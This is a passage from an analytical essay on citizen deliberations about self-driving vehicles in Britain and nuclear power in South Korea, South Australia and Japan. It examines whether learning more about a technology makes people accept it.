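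This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on whether institutions change. Sciencewise-ERC (2011) reviewed earlier dialogues and found that their effect on the institutions that commissioned them "remains unclear". The evaluators of the self-driving dialogue did report that the government's centre for these vehicles had used the findings to make a case for funding and to inform its strategy, particularly how to communicate about the technology. A critic like Wynne would expect officials to change how they talk about a technology before they change their plans for it. However, the evaluators reported too soon to see most changes in policy, and the dialogue also led to plans for further engagement.

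Stilgoe and Tom Cohen, who both contributed to that dialogue, later took a position between Wynne's and the practitioners'. *Rejecting acceptance* concludes that dialogue can change established ideas about a technology and about the public, but only if policymakers are open to it. They would rather judge how a government listens over time than each event separately. By that standard, a French commission that has little money but can question the operator year after year may be more valuable than a single well-run weekend event.

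## What citizens concluded after deliberating on self-driving vehicles and nuclear power

If ignorance is the main reason people reject a technology, those who spend several days learning about it should end up more favourable. Deliberations are the closest anyone has come to testing this with ordinary citizens. Participants also meet each other, get paid and feel that someone is listening, so something other than the facts might change their minds. But if they didn't become more favourable, that would still be a problem for the deficit model, since few other members of the public will ever learn as much.

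### Britain's 2018 workshops on self-driving vehicles

The Department for Transport and Sciencewise spent about £300,000 on the British dialogue about self-driving vehicles. The consultancy Traverse ran it with researchers from University College London and published the results in 2019. The workshops took place between October and December 2018 in Abergavenny, Glasgow, Leeds, Millbrook and Milton Keynes. Each group met for an evening, a full day and a half day, and 158 people came to at least two of the three sessions.

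On the first evening, participants looked at posters about the technology and listed its advantages and drawbacks. In the second session, they questioned specialists and considered three possible futures, ranging from little change to most road vehicles driving themselves. Each participant chose five concerns from a list of 33, such as road safety or affordability, and judged whether each future would be better or worse than today. In the last session, they wrote principles for the government to follow.

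Participants voted on the technology's likely effects before the workshops and at the end of each one. The counts that McCool published give these percentages (the rest were neutral):

| When people voted | Good for society | Bad for society | Good for me and my family | Bad for me and my family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the workshops | 82% | 5% | 81% | 4% |
| After the first | 64% | 12% | 56% | 12% |
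| After the second | 66% | 11% | 65% | 10% |
| After the third | 73% | 9% | 62% | 10% |

Most participants were still positive at the end, but fewer than at the start. Support fell most after the first evening, when they had just listed the drawbacks, and later sessions reversed only part of the fall. In the vote on society, the first fall was 18 percentage points, which is large, although McCool calls it small. Most of the lost support turned into neutrality rather than hostility, which suggests that some of the original enthusiasm came from not having thought much about the subject.

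Participants remembered this differently. When the independent evaluators asked them at the end how their views compared with before, most said they were more positive or about the same. They may have forgotten the answers they gave during recruitment, or they may have been polite after a pleasant few days for which they each earned up to £300. Either way, asking people the same question before and after is a much better way to measure a change in their views than asking them whether their views have changed.

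In the same questionnaire, 82 per cent said they had learned a lot. Some of what they learned relieved their worries. Many had wanted to know who would be responsible after a crash, and specialists reassured them by explaining the existing law and how insurance might work. But McCool also reports that answers led to new questions. After discussing a central system for controlling the vehicles, for example, some people began to worry about what would happen if it failed. Most participants wanted to understand the new risks, not just to know that self-driving vehicles would be safer on average.

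Participants' views on what would ease their concerns also changed. After the second workshop, 39 of 149 voters said that being able to take control of the vehicle would help most, and only 9 chose regulation by a government body. After the third, 29 of 151 chose taking control and 20 chose regulation. Discussion may explain the shift, though the numbers are too small to be sure. Some participants pointed out that a passenger absorbed in a book would be slow to take over in an emergency.

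Riding in a self-driving pod at ten miles an hour, or in a car with a safety driver, made some participants think full automation was further away than they had assumed. It did not make people impatient to have the vehicles. McCool concludes that wider exposure to the technology won't automatically relieve people's concerns.

### Six conditions

By the end, most participants were willing to use self-driving vehicles under certain conditions. A few would use them only as a last resort, and a few would never use them. McCool groups the conditions under six headings:

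1. The vehicles must be proven safe and secure.
2. Everyone must be able to benefit, including disabled people and people in rural areas.
3. The vehicles must be good for society and for jobs.
4. People must keep control of their transport choices.
5. There must be clear rules about who is accountable.
6. New bodies must oversee the technology.

A company could partly meet the first condition by publishing a good crash record. Most of the others require practical action, such as running a service in a village where it loses money. If the deficit model fully explained public acceptance, people who had spent two months on the subject should have had fewer demands of this kind.

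### The sponsor's aims

The evaluators thought the workshops went well, and about 95 per cent of participants considered the information balanced. But the evaluators thought Traverse had too little direct contact with the officials who would act on the findings, because the main user was the government's centre for self-driving vehicles and another team managed the project. They also found that the topic was so broad that some parts got little attention, and that the discussion depended partly on which specialist happened to be in the room. The third workshop had only two specialists for three tables.

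The evaluators did not accuse the department of steering anyone, but there are signs of tension between its aims and an open discussion. In the foreword, the head of the centre wrote that public trust was needed to achieve "the full benefits promised by these technologies". He also chaired the group that checked the materials for balance. The evaluators rightly saw this as a sign of commitment, but someone who already expects large benefits is an odd choice to judge whether a briefing is fair to people who doubt those benefits.

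The project was also supposed to ask what role the government should play in developing and introducing self-driving vehicles. The organisers gave this question lower priority to make time for one about whether people would share vehicles. Participants rarely brought up sharing unprompted, but they talked about the government anyway. They demanded new oversight bodies, partly because they doubted that the government would put safety before commercial pressure.

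Many participants also believed that self-driving vehicles were coming whatever the public thought. People who believe this have little reason to argue against the vehicles and may as well try to get good terms. The six conditions may therefore make the group look more accepting than it would have been if refusal had seemed possible.

Stilgoe, who helped run the dialogue, observed that the minister responsible stressed the positive findings when he wrote about them. Stilgoe thought the results should not count as either an endorsement or a veto of the technology.

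### The Great Self-Driving Exploration

In 2022 the Department for Transport ran a second exercise in three places that had seen few or no trials of self-driving vehicles: Alnwick in rural Northumberland, Manchester, and Taunton in Somerset. The department's *The Great Self-Driving Exploration* (2023) describes the results. The main group had 241 members, including 64 people whose views the department particularly wanted to hear, such as teenagers and disabled people. Members attended workshops over three weeks and rode in a six-seat shuttle and a two-seat pod.

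Unlike the organisers of the earlier dialogue, the researchers also surveyed people who were less involved, including some who took a ride without attending any workshops. They also polled 750 local residents before the trials and another 750 afterwards, and questioned 4,027 people nationally for a baseline.

The exercise was partly meant to find better ways to persuade the public. Its aims included finding out how to communicate safety information effectively and gathering evidence for "behavioural change interventions" that would help the public accept the vehicles. But citizens were also asked what role, if any, they wanted the vehicles to play in their local transport.

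The share of the main group who said they knew at least a fair amount about self-driving vehicles rose from 11 to 82 per cent. Participants were rating their own knowledge, but they also became better at describing the rules for using the vehicles. Some were still confused about how much automation was legal on British roads.

People who began without an opinion usually formed one, and it was usually favourable. Those who already had an opinion, positive or negative, tended to keep it. The deficit model works fairly well for people who say they don't know enough to decide, who made up a quarter of the group at the start, but badly for the opponents it is supposed to explain. But fewer than one in ten participants opposed the vehicles in the first workshop, and the group was more optimistic about technology than the other people surveyed.

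According to the department, rides did more than information to make people comfortable with using the vehicles. Women were less comfortable than men before riding but about as comfortable afterwards. People who only took a ride also became more comfortable, but 450 of them answered the survey beforehand and only 352 afterwards. If those who disliked the ride were less likely to answer the second survey, the results overstate the improvement. Bad rides made people less comfortable. Unexpected emergency stops disappointed people, and some sceptics took the safety operator's presence as proof that the vehicles weren't ready.

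Participants were influenced most by learning that human error plays a part in a high percentage of collisions. From then on, they broadly accepted that self-driving vehicles could make roads safer. The statistic is true, but it is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a computer that never gets drunk may still make mistakes that a sober human wouldn't. Waymo's record is much better evidence and has since shown that the conclusion was right for at least one company, but most of that record did not exist in 2022.

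Participants set conditions similar to those of the earlier group. They wanted extensive testing, a gradual introduction, low fares and consultation with local people, and they preferred public transport to private cars. They found it harder to say where the vehicles should be used. People in Alnwick and Taunton thought they would suit cities better, while people in Manchester thought they would suit towns and the countryside.

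Why support rose in this exercise after falling in the earlier one is unclear. The two exercises asked different questions, and the first survey in 2018 found so much enthusiasm that support had more room to fall than to rise. The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg had also happened only a few months before the first workshops, and participants mentioned it early on. The later group heard more about safety. Local residents who neither rode nor attended workshops also became more positive after the trials, so something other than the workshops may explain part of the rise.

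### Whether the British exercises changed policy

The first dialogue influenced how officials talked about the vehicles, but its evaluators did not expect it to substantially change the goals of the government's strategy.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 later gave participants some of what they had asked for. It requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, makes companies responsible for how their vehicles drive, and provides for independent investigation of incidents. But the Law Commission had begun a three-year review before the first workshop, and it held its own consultations. Parliament might well have passed the same law without either exercise. There is better evidence that the exercises changed the government's communication than its policy.

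### South Korea: two half-built reactors

South Korea's 2017 deliberation on nuclear power began with stronger disagreement. President Moon Jae-in had promised to move the country away from it, but the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 reactors were already about 30 per cent complete, as Power Magazine reported. An earthquake had recently struck within 50 kilometres of the site, and The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) says it increased local fears.

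The committee in charge asked the 471 participants for their opinion at three points:

| When people answered | Finish the reactors | Stop for good | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First telephone survey | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Start of the final weekend | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| End of the final weekend | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |

When the committee finally asked participants to choose a side, 59.5 per cent wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5 per cent wanted to stop. Jung (2017), in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*, quotes the committee's chairman as saying that participants had become "increasingly convinced" and that many of those in their twenties and thirties had changed their views. VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors* reports that a stable supply of electricity was one of the main reasons people gave.

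Participants learned a good deal, answering about three of eight factual questions correctly at the start and about six at the end. Support for finishing the reactors rose, as the deficit model would predict, but support for stopping them rose too, by 12 points. Most of the change came from undecided people making up their minds, and they divided in roughly the same way as everyone else. Among people who had an opinion, 57 per cent wanted to finish the reactors at the start and 59 per cent at the end.

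Several researchers have looked more closely at the effect of learning. One analysis found that how much participants learned was associated with forming an opinion but not with switching sides, much as in the later British exercise. *How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear energy* (2020) reports that the role of learning depended on which way people's opinions moved, and that learning deepened political divisions over the reactors. This resembles Kahan's finding that people with more scientific knowledge are further apart in their views, although here the same people were learning over a month.

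The format of deliberation also seems to have mattered. *Deliberative Effect and Opinion Changes* reports that small-group discussions had an especially strong influence on whether people changed their choice. Televised debates favoured stopping the reactors, while debates between experts favoured finishing them. Overall, the study found that deliberation did not push people in any one direction.

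In the final survey, 53.2 per cent of participants wanted South Korea to reduce its reliance on nuclear power, 35.5 per cent wanted to keep it the same and only 9.7 per cent wanted to increase it. Since 59.5 per cent wanted to finish these two reactors, and the two majorities add up to 112.7 per cent, at least 12.7 per cent of participants, or about 60 people, must have wanted both to finish the reactors and to have less nuclear power in the long run.

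World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* reported that Moon promised to "quickly resume" construction. He also kept to his wider policy, and his government dropped plans for six further reactors within days. Both decisions matched what the majority had said.

The Diplomat criticized the process for giving too little time to deliberation and too little attention to people living near the site. *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, an essay in The Dissolve, argued that participants had fallen for the sunk cost fallacy, like someone who sits through a bad film because they have paid for the ticket. It also argued that participants hadn't started from a neutral position, because schools, media and government had taught most of them for decades that nuclear power was the future.

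The Dissolve's first objection is only partly right. The $1.4 billion already spent was gone either way and should not have counted. But finishing a reactor that is 30 per cent complete costs less than building a new one, so a sensible person can support finishing it while opposing new reactors. We can't tell from the votes how many participants reasoned this way and how many simply disliked waste.

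### South Australia: other countries' nuclear waste

A year earlier, a South Australian jury of more than 300 citizens, much larger than most citizens' juries, had reached the opposite conclusion. In May 2016 a royal commission had advised the state to consider storing used nuclear fuel from other countries. It estimated that the state could make a profit of over A$100 billion. The premier, Jay Weatherill, then asked the jury under what circumstances, if any, the state should pursue the idea.

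The jurors met for six days in October and November 2016, read the commission's evidence and helped choose the witnesses they questioned. Two-thirds concluded that the state should not take the waste under any circumstances. The other third were willing to continue with the plan under certain conditions.

Safety was only one of the majority's reasons. Many jurors thought Aboriginal people had not consented to the plan and had a right to refuse it. They doubted the profit forecast, which relied heavily on one consultancy's assumptions about what other countries would pay. They also didn't trust the government to manage such a project well or to keep its promises. More information about packaging spent fuel would not have answered these objections, although better evidence about the price might have answered their doubts about profit.

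Weatherill then proposed a referendum, but the opposition party had turned against the plan, and in June 2017 he declared it dead. The jury delivered a verdict rather than a series of polls, so its report can't show how many jurors had changed their minds.

### Japan: how much nuclear power after Fukushima

Japan's government held a deliberative poll in August 2012, 17 months after the Fukushima accident. It asked participants whether nuclear power should supply none, 15 per cent, or 20 to 25 per cent of the country's electricity in 2030. The organisers telephoned 6,849 people, and 285 of them came to Tokyo for a weekend.

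Support for having no nuclear power rose from 33 per cent in the telephone survey to 41 per cent when participants arrived and 47 per cent when they left. More than half of the increase came before the discussions began. Participants had received a briefing by then, but they had also had time to read the news and talk to their families, so it is unclear how much the briefing contributed. Support for the two other options ended about where it began, so here too the increase came largely from people without a clear preference. Participants put safety ahead of cost and a secure energy supply.

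The government also invited anyone to send written comments. It received about 89,000, and nearly nine in ten were in favour of having no nuclear power. The weekend's 47 per cent is a much more believable measure of public opinion, because the participants came from a random sample and had heard the case for each option.

In September 2012 the government announced a goal of ending nuclear power in the 2030s. Business groups protested, and the cabinet did not formally adopt the full strategy. The governing party lost the election that December, and the new government abandoned the goal.

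### Why the nuclear results differed

| | South Korea, 2017 | South Australia, 2016 | Japan, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Finish two reactors? | Store foreign waste? | How much nuclear power in 2030? |
| Already spent | $1.4 billion | Little | Existing reactors |
| Government's apparent preference | Stop | Go ahead | 15% |
| Result | 59.5% for finishing | Two-thirds against | 47% for none |
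| What the government did | Resumed construction, dropped plans for other reactors | Dropped the plan | Announced a phase-out that did not last |

Participants' knowledge probably rose in all three countries. The evidence is clearest in South Korea, where the committee tested people repeatedly, but the South Australian jurors very likely learned something too in six days of questioning witnesses. Yet support for the nuclear option rose in one country and fell in another, and a large majority rejected it in the third. Support for nuclear power also fell during another deliberative poll on energy. These results would be hard to explain if learning about nuclear power reliably made people favour it.

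The South Australians and the Japanese may have learned the wrong things, or still been mistaken about radiation when they voted. To support this explanation, a defender of the deficit model would have to show that the people who knew most about radiation at the end were the ones who voted in favour, and South Korea's results suggest that knowledge doesn't predict people's votes so neatly.

The question participants were asked explains the results better, and the best evidence comes from South Korea. The same people, given the same briefing on the same weekend, gave an answer that pleased the nuclear industry when asked about two reactors and one that displeased it when asked about the country's long-term policy. If they had been asked only about long-term policy, South Korea's result would have resembled Japan's. South Australians faced a different sort of question, since they would have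 been accepting other people's waste and could refuse without losing any electricity.

The money already spent on Shin-Kori 5 and 6 probably increased support for finishing the reactors in South Korea, for both good and bad reasons. Sunk costs mattered less in South Australia, which had no half-finished building to abandon. But many participants in Japan wanted to give up the country's dozens of existing reactors, which had cost far more than Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Sunk costs therefore can't explain everything, at least when a recent accident counts against nuclear power.

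Trust is harder to assess. South Australian jurors named distrust of the government as a reason for refusing, and the Fukushima accident had badly damaged the reputation of Japan's nuclear companies and regulators. South Korea had also had scandals, including forged safety certificates for reactor parts, but no accident on that scale. The three countries differ in so many other ways that nobody can isolate the effect of trust. In a fairer test, researchers would ask randomly chosen groups the same question and vary only who would run the project.

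The results count against the idea that organisers steered participants towards the government's preferred outcome. Moon wanted to stop the reactors, Weatherill was keen to pursue the waste plan, and observers generally thought that Japan's government preferred the 15 per cent option. Participants reached a different conclusion in each case. This is reassuring, but these cases may be famous because their results were surprising, and deliberations in which participants agree with the sponsor attract less attention.

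### How far the results can be trusted

The groups were small. South Korea's was large enough to show a clear majority, with a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points, but the British dialogue had only about 30 people in each place. It found no apparent differences between old and young participants, but it may have had too few of each to detect any.

None of these exercises had a proper control group. The month before South Korea's final vote was full of news about the reactors, and some undecided people would have made up their minds anyway. The British residents' polls in 2022 come closest to a comparison, and they showed that opinion shifted among people who had not taken part.

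It is also unclear how long the changes last. Six months after the 2018 workshops, the evaluators sent participants a follow-up survey. The 20 people who replied were still generally positive, but the views of the others are unknown. In the other energy poll, up to about 30 per cent of participants changed their preferences substantially, both just after the event and again over the following months, so the opinions they held when they left were not very settled.

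Even a perfect deliberation would show only what people think after learning more than almost any voter will. Weatherill's proposed referendum would have put the waste plan to about a million South Australians, most of whom had not questioned any witnesses. They might have agreed with the jury, perhaps because they trusted people like themselves who had studied the evidence, or they might have voted for the plan because of the money. Either result would have been a poor guide to how well the jurors had judged the evidence.
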